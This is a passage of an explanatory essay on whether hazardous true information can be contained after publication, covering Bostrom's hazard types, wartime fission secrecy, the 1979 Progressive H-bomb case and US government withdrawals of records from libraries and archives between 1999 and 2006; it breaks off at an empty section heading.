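# Containing hazardous information after it has been published

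## What is hazardous information, and what would it mean to contain it?

Hazardous information is true information that can do harm, or help someone do harm, once it spreads. Weapon designs are the standard example, but the address of a witness in hiding also qualifies. States, firms, journals and individual scientists have long tried to keep such information from people who might misuse it, usually before it is published. But much of it is already public, in libraries, databases and private copies, and containing that part is a different and harder problem.

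The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information that may cause harm, or enable someone to cause it, spreads or might spread. The definition excludes falsehoods, which also do damage but which people can fight with corrections. It also excludes orders, such as a dictator's proclamation of an invasion, which causes harm but not by informing anyone. An information hazard is always a hazard to particular people, and others may benefit from the same information, as when the police learn where a criminal is hiding. Bostrom catalogued these hazards without estimating how serious they are or weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so his definition alone is not an argument for secrecy.

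### Four kinds of hazard

His catalogue is long, and four of its entries matter for containment.

The danger of a *data hazard* comes from specific details. Bostrom's example is the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A more everyday example is the combination of a safe, since knowing only that the safe has a combination doesn't help someone open it.

An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can enable harm even without the details. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea that nuclear fission could drive a bomb, because they can work out the rest. Sometimes it is useful just to know that something has worked. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a programme to build an atomic bomb could succeed, which the American physicists had not known when they began.

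An *attention hazard* is the added risk that comes from pointing people to a dangerous idea, even one already in print. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm, and anyone who singles out the most potent ones does part of that search for him. Earnest public discussion of one's own weak points can have this effect, and so can clumsy suppression. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

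A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can imitate, such as a process, a way of organising work, or a person. A firm can copy how its rival runs a factory, and people can imitate a bad role model, without seeing any document.

How well hazardous information can be contained depends on its type. A blueprint can be locked away, but an idea can be passed on in a sentence, and nobody can unlearn it on request. A template, meaning an example that others can copy, is visible to anyone who watches. When the hazard comes from drawing attention to information, trying to contain it may increase the risk.

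Since 1945, American classification officials have also distinguished between subjective and objective secrets, as the historian of science Peter Galison describes in *Removing Knowledge* (2004). Subjective secrets, such as the hour of tomorrow's parachute drop, are short, easily changed, and useless once the troops have landed. Objective secrets are facts about nature or technique that do not expire and that anyone with enough effort and equipment can determine. Galison's example is the number of neutrons that a splitting uranium nucleus gives off. Most hazardous scientific knowledge is objective in this sense, so any attempt to contain it faces the problem of rediscovery, in which someone finds the same thing through independent research or inference.

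### Three aims

Containment means any measure that limits who can get or use hazardous information, before or after publication. The word covers three aims that people often treat as one.

One way to contain hazardous information is to stop it from being published. An author can hold back a paper, an editor can delay it, or a government can classify it. At this stage few people have the material, and someone could in principle list them all.

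Another way to contain published information is to limit access to it. A library might move a book from the open shelves to a supervised room, or a database might start to require credentials. Some readers will still reach the information. These limits work largely through friction, the extra time, money or effort now needed to reach it.

The most ambitious aim is retroactive removal, which means withdrawing, reclassifying or destroying information after it has been public. Selective removal does this only to the items that someone judges dangerous.

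Evidence about one of these aims is a poor guide to the others. A well-kept wartime secret shows that a group of people can agree not to publish, but it has almost no bearing on whether anyone could recall a paper that a thousand libraries already hold. Containment is also not the only response to a hazard. Bostrom's list of responses begins with doing nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. It also includes investing less in certain discoveries and publishing more when partial knowledge is the danger.

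An extreme form of removal is the history-screen, an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's fiction about a world called dath ilan. There, a whole society seals the record of its past, including the harmless parts, so that nobody can find dangerous knowledge in it or infer such knowledge from what remains. People disagree about whether a real society could do this, and about whether the protection would justify losing access to the past and trusting the custodians of the sealed records.

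### Where knowledge resides after publication

A measured number published in a physics journal exists in many places besides the original document. Copies sit on library shelves, in readers' filing cabinets, and on servers and private drives. Handbooks repeat the number, and other papers build on it without stating it, so a competent reader could work backwards to it. The people who measured, checked or taught it remember it, and they also have tacit knowledge, the practical skill that documents do not fully convey. Someone can also recover the number by examining a machine built to it. Trained AI models are the newest place where the number can exist. A language model whose training text contained it may be able to state it with no document at hand, and deleting the text afterwards does not change the model.

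Some of this spread happens even inside a system designed to stop it. Under American rules, a document that draws on classified material inherits the highest classification among its sources. Galison cites official figures showing that in 2001 officials made 260,678 original decisions to classify something and 32,760,209 derivative ones, about 126 for each original. The ratio gives only a rough idea of how much later work grows out of a piece of useful information under secrecy rules, because a derivative decision is not the same thing as a copy of a particular secret.

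Galison's other example is isotope separation. The US Department of Energy leaves new methods unclassified while universities and companies develop them, because it needs their work. It classifies a method only once the method shows a reasonable prospect of producing weapons material in practical quantities. By then, knowledge of the method has already spread among skilled operators, companies and graduate students, and through journal articles.

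### The physicists' silence

The best-known case of scientists trying to contain knowledge on their own initiative concerned nuclear fission. They tried only to prevent publication, and their first attempt failed.

In December 1938 chemists in Germany found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. If each split releases enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about such reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only among themselves. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart used the participants' papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. When Szilard raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in early 1939, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" By March, though, Fermi had agreed to have the *Physical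 Review* hold the group's papers on neutron emission, and Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what and when. The journals would delay printing, and manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

Leading British physicists agreed, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues feared losing priority and funding and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. They also believed the Americans had already let the news out, because a press agency had reported a related but harmless result from Washington in February. The official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes his refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*.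 On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Soon German scientists had written to two ministries, and in Britain George Thomson had decided to alert the government. Weart credits the French paper with setting off official research in both countries.

The importance of that paper is easy to overstate, however. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, describe the prospect of a fission bomb as common knowledge in 1939, discussed in newspapers, in magazines and on the radio. The idea hazard had already spread, so secrecy could protect only data and some further ideas that few people had yet had. Even those ideas were quickly rediscovered. Weart lists groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union that each reached the unpublished conclusion that a reactor would work, given a suitable material to slow the neutrons.

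The second attempt to withhold fission research went better. In 1940 Szilard held back his long paper on reactors and persuaded others to hold back theirs. The government's uranium committee left the matter to the physicists. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors, offering to have a committee review fission papers before publication. Sensitive papers would go only to a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks his committee controlled what American journals printed on fission. Conditions were unusually favorable. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, the authors kept their claim to priority, and France was falling as Breit sent his letters.

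The screening was incomplete. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a first step on the route to plutonium because they had missed its connection with fission. The censorship was also noticeable. A wartime item in TIME announced that it was voluntary and remarked that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. Any subscriber could see that something was missing, and roughly in which field.

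### Did it keep the Germans from graphite?

The largest effect claimed for the silence concerns the choice of a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a promising choice. Fermi thought it absurd to withhold the result and lost his temper with Szilard, but he kept quiet when a senior colleague asked him to. German physicists spent the war trying to use heavy water as a moderator and never had enough of it. Galison links their difficulty directly to the withheld result and calls the effect of the publication ban "immediate".

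Weart is more careful and adds a step. German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too much. A published American figure could have shown them their mistake, and Weart writes that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if it had been printed. On this account, secrecy helped only because the Germans had made an error. It also left British researchers, who were on the same side, thinking carbon was an unlikely choice.

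Even the error may be largely a legend. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reexamined the German wartime reports and modelled Walther Bothe's decisive experiment of January 1941 with modern data. Bothe's reading was roughly 20 percent too high because he relied on a faulty prewar value that the Americans were also using. Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German programme, later blamed air gaps between Bothe's blocks, but these made no appreciable difference. More than half of the absorption came from actual impurities in the graphite. The best graphite that German industry made in quantity was less pure than any that Fermi's group considered.

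The Germans learned of the contamination without an American paper, when Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen reported it in April 1941. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged the problem but still rejected graphite, on the ground that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Coke, the raw material, was very scarce, and the main manufacturer's imports from America had stopped in January 1940. The Americans had also seriously considered other moderators until they found an exceptionally pure source at home.

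If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's number that pure carbon was worth having, but they would still have needed to obtain it. The number might have prompted them to look for better material sooner, since it would have reached Germany months before Bothe's experiment and matched Heisenberg's theoretical prediction from 1939, almost certainly by a fluke of Fermi's method. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied slightly purer graphite in 1940, but Park and colleagues suspect he meant a heat treatment, which would not have removed the most important impurity. Shortages and war priorities seem enough to explain the German decision, and Galison's sentence attributes more to the silence than this record supports.

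Plutonium may be the better case. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting the reactions that produce it, though he didn't grasp the full military significance, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. Weart thinks the paper could have given the Germans and others an essential clue. Bernstein notes in *Secrets*, a review of a history of nuclear secrecy, that the letters reporting the element's discovery also stayed unpublished until after the war. We can only guess what German physicists would have made of the paper or the letters.

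In April 2014, Grace asked Wellerstein, who wrote that history, what Szilard's campaign had achieved (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). He said it had "a modest amount of success" and that its importance lay in the habit of reviewing papers for security before publication. That habit passed from the physicists to civilian government committees and then to the army, which took over the bomb programme. The people who started it thought it would be temporary, and even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but secrecy about the bomb became permanent.

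## Why is published information so hard to take back?

In 1940 Breit's committee could hold back a fission paper because only a few people had the manuscript and an editor had agreed to wait. Once a paper is published, nobody can list everyone who has a copy, later works repeat its contents, and other people may be able to work out the same thing themselves.

### Counting the copies

In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear weapons programme, objected to an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. *Scientific American* stopped its presses, changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. A single publisher had printed every copy and knew how many there were.

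Suppose 500 libraries and private owners each hold a copy of a report, and a government has a 99 percent chance of destroying each copy. On average, 500 × 0.01 = 5 copies survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance that at least one survives is about 99.3 percent. To reduce the chance of any copy surviving to 5 percent, the government would need about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each one.

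This calculation assumes that each copy survives or is destroyed independently of the others. If all 500 were in one warehouse and burned or survived together, the average would still be five, but there would be a 99 percent chance that nothing was left. Published copies are closer to independent because they have separate owners, but a search can still miss many at once. If 50 copies are in a country that refuses to cooperate, those 50 survive however thorough the search is elsewhere. A 99 percent success rate is also optimistic, since it assumes that the government knows where the copies are. A photocopy in someone's filing cabinet is not listed in any catalogue, and its owner can make another after the search has ended.

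Still, a surviving copy may be very hard to reach. Suppose the five surviving copies are in five of the original 500 places, and a reader doesn't know which. If she visits 20 of them at random, she has a little under a one in five chance of finding the report, whereas before the removal any single visit would have been enough. She also has to know that the report existed. So a removal that leaves some copies in place can still make the report much harder to get. That changes if one owner puts a scan on a public server, because everyone who can find the scan then has a copy.

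### Later works and other countries

Even if every copy of a paper disappeared, much of its content could remain in the textbooks, handbooks and later papers that draw on it. Handbooks may even improve on it, because their compilers choose the most reliable of several published values. Translations could also survive, because they have their own publishers and print runs.

Removing everything that could reveal a hazardous fact means removing more and more harmless material. Galison describes this dilemma for classification in general. If officials classify whole fields, they obstruct industry and their own laboratories, and end up with too many secrets to manage. In 1995 the National Research Council estimated that the Department of Energy held about 280 million classified pages on nuclear matters, which its reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to get through. But if officials remove only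 single facts, readers can fill the gaps from the surrounding material. Galison compares this to trying to make a picture unreadable by removing only its vital pixels. He thinks it fails because a fact makes sense only alongside theory and other facts.

National law limits which publications a government can control. An American court can order a Wisconsin magazine not to print something, but it cannot give that order to a publisher in Paris. Even at home, a 1982 presidential order on classification covered only information that the US government owned, produced or controlled. Before classifying anything, a Defense Department official is supposed to find out what has already appeared in print in the United States and abroad, and what unfriendly countries know but haven't published. Recalling a published paper would take agreement among many governments, and in 1939 Szilard could not get agreement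 even from one laboratory in Paris.

### Facts that others can find again

Objective secrets are facts of nature, which people can still discover even if every document is gone. Subjective secrets, such as a commander's plans, often need no recall because the commander can change them after a leak. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, traces this distinction to the physicist Louis Ridenour in *Subjective and Objective Secrets* (1993).

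Secrecy cannot keep objective secrets from a competent stranger for good, although they have some protection because they usually take long reports to explain and only people with technical training can use them. Ridenour gave a Senate committee an example in February 1946. His listeners had no way of learning a number he had thought of and kept to himself, but if he withheld how much uranium a bomb needs, they would only have to find it out without his help.

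Removing an objective secret from circulation can at best make someone repeat the work of discovering it. Quist allows that such secrets can last a long time when discovery takes much effort. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told Congress in 1945 that other nations could solve the same problems if they spent the money, labour and time, and called it "merely a case of relative speed". During the Manhattan Project, officials deciding what to declassify used 15 person-years as a guideline for substantial effort. That much work might only briefly delay a government with a large laboratory, but a small group might never complete it.

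Ridenour concluded instead, from the same facts, that secrecy could protect scientific knowledge only for a while. He thought a country would do better to let its scientists talk freely and stay ahead, an approach he called "security by achievement". That may work against a rival state, but it helps little when the worry is that anyone at all will acquire a weapon.

### Harmless pieces

Sometimes no single publication contains the secret, but a reader can work it out by combining several. American lawyers and intelligence officers call this the mosaic problem. Jaffer points out in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that nobody disputes that minor facts can become significant in combination. Disputes begin when a government uses this as an argument, usually for withholding information that looks innocent.

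Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1993) discusses a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. It is then hard to decide whether a list of 23 silos, or of 499, should be secret. The Energy Department's answer was a rule known as the keystone principle, under which officials who divide classified information into parts must keep at least one part classified.

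Quist concludes that a plain collection of unclassified facts should never be classified. He argues that because releasing one unclassified item does no damage, releasing any number of them also does none. That doesn't always follow, since a thief who can't open a safe with one digit of its combination can open it with all of them. His better argument is that an adversary can compile whatever an official can compile from open sources. In 1956 a Defense Department committee of four retired senior officers and a former assistant secretary came to a similar view, and described the classification of such collections as an "attempt to do the impossible".

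When a collection reveals a secret, Quist thinks someone probably made a mistake earlier by releasing a piece without working out what an expert could infer from it. The remedy is to classify that piece. The US Army did roughly this after a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. A trial court ordered the Army to release them, noting that different people could have asked for the units one at a time. The Army then changed its rules so that even one unit's ratings were confidential, and in 1982 an appeals court ruled in its favor. But this remedy works only if the key piece is still under control. If the piece is already in libraries, classifying it doesn't bring it back, and officials may be unable to tell which other pieces readers hold.

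Quist makes an exception for collections that required expertise. A specialist who picks the reliable figures out of many doubtful ones adds information that wasn't in any of the sources, and that information may itself be secret. This exception matters a great deal for hazardous information because, although a well-staffed intelligence service can do its own sorting, a less capable reader may have access to all the pieces and not recognise them.

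### The list as a guide

A removal list is itself an expert compilation of this kind. Each title on it may be public, but the list shows which ones experts judged dangerous. That creates an attention hazard, and under Quist's own test officials might have to classify the list. Yet 500 librarians would need to know the titles to withdraw the reports, and the more people who receive the list, the more likely it is to leak. Even without a leak, a reader who kept an old catalogue could compare it with the new one and reconstruct part of the list. Officials could add harmless titles to hide which ones are dangerous, but libraries would then have to withdraw harmless work too.

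The Defense Department used to publish indexes of the titles of its technical reports. It later began to classify the indexes because it thought they revealed the direction of military research, even though the titles themselves were unclassified. If a list of titles alone can be sensitive, a list of items chosen because they are dangerous is more sensitive.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Most of these obstacles came together in 1979, when the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on a doctrine for nuclear weapons information known as "born secret". Ordinary information becomes classified when an official decides it should be, but under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, nuclear weapons information is classified as soon as it exists, whoever wrote it. Galison notes that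 if he wrote down a new idea for a nuclear weapon, the law would strictly forbid him to possess his own page. The 1954 act calls this material Restricted Data, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government hasn't declassified. The act forbids anyone to disclose it with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

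The article's author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons. He had no security clearance and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months, with the Energy Department's permission, he visited weapons facilities and interviewed employees, and he pieced together a design. People often describe the design as the product of open sources, which is broadly fair, although one of the people he spoke to may have accidentally revealed something classified.

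The magazine sent the manuscript to the department in February 1979 to check its accuracy. Officials offered to help rewrite the sensitive passages, the editors refused, and the government sued. It argued that it could censor even public information if an author had combined it in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The experts disagreed about how much the article added. Bethe, whose own article had been burned in 1950, swore that the published literature did not reveal the design concepts in Morland's manuscript. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that any competent colleague could derive them from an encyclopedia entry. Another affidavit for the defence, which the magazine printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, put the basic "secret" at eleven lines of the manuscript. If so, there are important exceptions to the usual description of objective secrets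 as long and diffuse, and the central idea of a weapon can be nearly as easy to pass on as the date of a landing.

In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the first of its kind in American history as far as he knew. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not in the public realm. Even where the facts were public, he added, Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant ones and to guess well. Warren thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But it might help a medium-sized country avoid some blind alleys, and he thought the time saved could matter a great deal. He also reasoned that a later court could correct the error if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could reverse a nuclear war.

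Warren's best argument was about time. Twenty-six years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one. An idea that looks obvious once explained may still be hard to find. Warren recalled that in the late 1930s the French physicists had left an elementary step out of their chain reaction equation, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. A professor at MIT had for years challenged his graduate students to design a hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded.

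The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of a weapons laboratory's library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled that the mistake had not put them in the public domain. A group of government scientists complained to a senator that the official affidavits had in effect confirmed Morland's design, which nobody could otherwise have deduced from unclassified information. The Energy Department classified their letter, but a student newspaper printed it. Then a computer programmer who collected nuclear weapons information as a hobby wrote a letter describing what he had deduced from public sources, including his own design. The department classified this letter too and obtained an order against the student newspaper, but on 16 September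 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published it.

The government then asked the courts to dismiss the case as moot, because an injunction against one magazine no longer protected anything. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* attributes the government's decision to a series of events that included publication by other newspapers. The magazine published Morland's article in November. No appeals court had ruled on whether the government can declare a private citizen's own deductions secret.

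The case is better evidence about rediscovery than about retroactive removal, because the government was trying to stop a new article, and the older publications that Morland had drawn on remained available. The programmer had not seen Morland's article, and his design was not as good, but two people without clearances had independently come close enough for the government to try to silence both of them. The case never established whether publication saved any country time, as Warren feared it would.

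The lawsuit also caused much of the failure to contain the information. It prompted people to look for documents that would support the defence, and it produced affidavits that showed readers Morland was largely right. A month after the article appeared, he printed corrections based partly on what he had learned during the case. Newspapers around the world carried the story, and readers in New Zealand could learn Morland's name and subject from *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. Warren had foreseen some of this. He took up a suggestion from the Federation of American Scientists that the two sides settle privately through mediators, but they did not agree to it.

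Published information may be easier to take back when it is withdrawn quietly. *Scientific American* changed Bethe's article without a court fight, and federal agencies later removed about 9,500 public documents from the open shelves of the US National Archives, according to a count published by the History News Network. Both cases eventually became public, but researchers can't study a withdrawal that nobody noticed. The known cases therefore probably make removal look less successful than it has been, though nobody can say by how much.

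## What happened when governments tried to remove published material?

Quiet withdrawals are hard to study, but several that the US government made between 1999 and 2006 later became public. Agencies pulled a disc of water data, thousands of technical reports, more than 25,000 archival records and an entire website. Officials gave security as the reason, whereas libraries in other times and places were purged for political reasons. Nearly all the material came from government files, and much of it was kept in government buildings or on government servers, so it should have been easier to recall than an ordinary book or journal article.

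### The water-supply disc

The US Geological Survey, the federal agency that maps the country's land and water, published a CD-ROM about public water supplies. Copies went to 335 libraries in the federal depository programme, which supplies government publications for public use. On 5 October 2001, less than a month after the September 11 attacks, the Survey asked the Government Printing Office to have the libraries destroy their copies. The office wrote to all 335 a week later.

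The government knew which libraries had the disc and owned the copies, neither of which would have been true of a commercial book. Depository material remains federal property, according to the Government Printing Office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002). Since fiscal year 1995, the office had distributed 230,019 titles and recalled only 20, most often because they contained errors or were out of date.

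The order did not cover copies that people had obtained outside the programme. The letter went to 335 libraries, but the number of discs destroyed may have been different. The office also printed the letter in a newsletter for all 1,310 depository libraries and posted it online, so anyone could find out which disc the government now thought dangerous.

In a story carried by The Badger Herald (2002), the Survey's spokesman said there were "a thousand legitimate uses" for the data and that the agency just didn't want to offer it "on a silver platter". That is a reason to make the data harder to get, but ordering the destruction of every library copy goes well beyond it.

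### The 2002 memorandum and the Los Alamos reports

The next withdrawals were much larger and are less well documented. In January 2002 William Broad of the *New York Times* reported that the government was selling declassified documents about the production of biological weapons. Agencies responded by removing many thousands of declassified documents from public access. The Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* (2006) calls the removal "probably prudent", though it is otherwise critical of official secrecy and says that calling the documents "cookbooks" grossly exaggerated their usefulness.

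The White House set a general policy only afterwards. On 19 March 2002 the president's chief of staff told agencies to protect government information that could reasonably be expected to help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction, "regardless of its age" (Card, 2002, *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction*). The Associated Press reported that agencies were also to remove unclassified data that could help terrorists from their websites (Riechmann, 2002, *US Restricts Government Web Sites*). The White House press secretary explained that someone in Afghanistan could read the material online as easily as someone in America. In May the Energy Secretary passed the instruction on to his department (Abraham, 2002).

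It is hard to say how much agencies removed because of the memorandum. The Congressional Research Service points out that they were already using the loose label "sensitive but unclassified" before 2001. Not every later restriction, then, began with Card's memorandum. Open-government advocates accepted that agencies should keep weapons information from attackers, but worried that officials would use the guidelines to withhold much else.

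In the same year, Los Alamos National Laboratory, where American scientists had designed the first atomic bombs, blocked public access to thousands of unclassified reports on its website. Most were about nuclear science and technology, and some were historical or about policy. Two outside researchers acquired almost all of them and kept them publicly available, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

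The laboratory had complete control of its own server, but removing the reports from it did not take them out of circulation. A library knows how many discs it has to lend, whereas a website's owner may never learn that a visitor has copied the whole collection. If 50 visitors each had a 2 percent chance of copying it, the chance that at least one did would be about 64 percent. The removal probably still inconvenienced readers who didn't know about the other copies.

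### How much of the data could have helped an attacker?

The Geological Survey and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the military and intelligence services, later asked the research institute RAND how useful public maps and location data would be to terrorists. In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) worked out what an attacker would need to know and then looked for it in public sources.

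RAND considered choosing a target separately from planning the attack. Public data could help attackers choose, but there were so many possible targets, and so many ways to learn about them, that losing one source would make little difference. Planning required recent details about a site's interior, weak points and security, which agencies do not normally publish. RAND thought attackers would more likely get those details from direct observation, textbooks, trade journals or people who knew how such facilities worked.

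The team then identified 465 federal programmes and offices that published such data, searched more than 5,000 federal websites, and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to cover important sites. At most 37 of these (fewer than 6 percent) looked useful to an attacker, and at most six (fewer than 1 percent) looked both useful and hard to replace from another source. None was essential to an attacker. The team also examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government and concluded that companies, universities, local authorities and foreign publishers often had the same data or better.

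The team chose the datasets most likely to be sensitive, so the share across all federal data was presumably even lower. But counting datasets one by one can't show what someone might learn by combining them, and RAND did not rule out that attackers could exploit public data.

By the time RAND reported, agencies had already withdrawn the few datasets that were both useful to attackers and unique. The study suggests that a short list of withdrawals would have achieved most of whatever benefit there was. Further withdrawals mainly harmed other people, such as fishing crews who need accurate charts and emergency planners who need current maps. RAND recommended that before restricting a dataset, officials ask whether an attacker could use it, whether he could get the same information elsewhere, and whether the gain in security outweighed the harm to everyone else.

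### Records pulled from the National Archives

The records removed from the US National Archives were paper files, some of them half a century old, that researchers had been free to read and copy. Starting in 1999, several agencies rechecked these files for secrets released by mistake. The Air Force did so under a secret agreement with the Archives.

The researcher Matthew Aid complained to the Archives in December 2005 and followed up with 15 examples of withdrawn records. After the *New York Times* reported the story in February 2006, the head of the Archives halted the withdrawals until auditors could examine them, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. The agencies denied that they had reclassified anything, arguing that the records had been secret all along because nobody had properly declassified them, according to the Federation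 of American Scientists (2006).

The *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006), by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the US government, found ten separate efforts that had withdrawn at least 25,315 records. An earlier count had put the total at about 9,500 documents. The auditors examined 1,353 of the records, drawn from five of the efforts, and judged whether each one should be classified.

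| Who withdrew the records | Records withdrawn | Properly classified | Questionable | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library staff | 816 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, after a researcher put copies online | 254 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

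Across the whole sample, 64 percent of the records met the standard for classification, 12 percent were questionable and 24 percent were clearly wrong. Those figures give too much weight to the small efforts, because the auditors included all 134 of the emergency agency's records but only 403 of the Air Force's 17,702. Weighting each effort by the number of records it withdrew gives about 71 percent proper, 17 percent questionable and 12 percent clearly wrong. All of the emergency agency's records were judged clearly wrong on procedural grounds. The agency had properly released them in the 1990s, and the rules in 2002 did not allow anyone to reclassify them, whatever they contained.

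The correction makes the agencies look more careful, but the test for "properly classified" was easy to pass. A record passed if any of the information in it met the classification standard. Many of the CIA's records passed only because an official's name appeared on the list of recipients. At the Kennedy Library, where the auditors found 98 percent of their sample properly classified, agencies had already decided that 423 of the 816 records could go back on the shelves in whole or in part, and that only 43 should stay out entirely. They had not yet decided on most of the rest. The audit therefore shows how well officials followed the classification rules, but not how many of the records could have helped anyone do harm.

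The CIA also removed harmless records to hide which ones were sensitive. It was searching 55 boxes of State Department files from which reviewers had mistakenly released some documents. In its first pass, it picked out about half of the 3,147 records it eventually withdrew. After a closer look, it proposed to keep less than 1 percent of those secret in full and 68 percent in part, and to release the remaining 32 percent. In the end it withheld all of them, along with a similar number of unclassified records. Staff at the Archives assumed that everything on the CIA's list was secret. The repeated searches also left many of the boxes out of their original order.

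Some of the withdrawn material survived elsewhere. According to Burr's *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, the State Department had published a number of the documents years earlier. The CIA began its 2005 search only because a researcher had put copies on the internet, and taking the originals off the shelves did not affect those copies. About 28 of the 254 records it withdrew had apparently been properly released under the Freedom of Information Act. The auditors concluded that withdrawing a record often did little good if it had appeared elsewhere, and could increase the damage by drawing attention to it.

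From March 2003, American rules allowed an agency to reclassify properly released information only if its head or deputy head approved and the information "may be reasonably recovered". Agencies also had to report each reclassification to the oversight office, and no agency had reported one by the time of the audit.

After the audit, the agencies agreed to tell the public when they withdrew records and how many. The *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* gives the figures by quarter. Publishing this information makes it harder for officials to hide mistakes, but readers also learn from it that there is something to look for. The Archives had already been leaving a dated notice in place of each record it removed, so anyone who opened the box could see that something was gone.

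### The search for nuclear secrets

The Energy Department's searches of the Archives lasted longer. Congress ordered them in the defence act for fiscal year 1999, after allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage, and officials called them the Kyl-Lott reviews. The department looked for Restricted Data, such as weapon designs, and Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name and covers military matters such as the size of the stockpile and the location of weapons.

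By August 2006 the department had reviewed 204 million pages, at a cost of nearly $22 million, according to Burr. It had withdrawn 2,766 documents, in which it found 2,314 pages of Restricted Data and 4,326 pages of the other kind. That is about one secret page in every 31,000 reviewed, at about $3,300 each. The department probably didn't read all 204 million pages, since the Archives auditors put the number it had re-reviewed by April at a little over 35 million. Out of 35 million, the rate would be about one page in 5,300.

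The share of secret pages varied widely between the batches that the Department of Energy searched. In *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*, Aftergood (2006) describes a batch of more than 465,000 pages that contained 736 secret ones, or about one in 630. Another search found nine among 2.5 million. To secure those nine, the department removed seven reels of microfilm that also held 2,100 harmless pages, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack*. The department also removed whole documents. Its *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data* (2007) lists 1,193 secret pages in documents totaling 9,191 pages, so the department removed nearly seven other pages with each secret one.

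The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) criticised the department for carrying on as though no mistake was acceptable, even when one batch had an error rate below a thousandth of a percent, while historians waited for their records. The department replied that old designs can be the most dangerous, because a country or group building its first weapon would find a simple design from the 1950s easier to use than an advanced modern one. This is a good reason not to assume that information becomes harmless with age, but it applies to only about a third of the pages found. Most of the others may have concerned matters such as where America had once kept its weapons abroad, which Burr considered much less sensitive.

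Burr accepted that weapon designs should stay secret, but he doubted that an adversary would have found them among so many other papers. If the design pages had been scattered evenly, someone reading 1,000 pages a day would have needed about three months to find each one. That would deter a casual reader, but perhaps not a government. It's also unclear how many of the pages someone had copied before the reviewers arrived.

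Pentagon reviewers also tried to remove numbers that were already public. In the 1960s and 1970s, defence secretaries had announced in public reports that the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. By 2006 reviewers were blacking out these figures in old documents before release, including in charts from a public 1971 report. Burr filled in many of the blanks by looking up the old reports. He added in an update that the Pentagon had released the 1971 charts in full that September, after an appeal. The only visible effect of the removal was to make the documents harder to read.

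### The captured Iraqi documents

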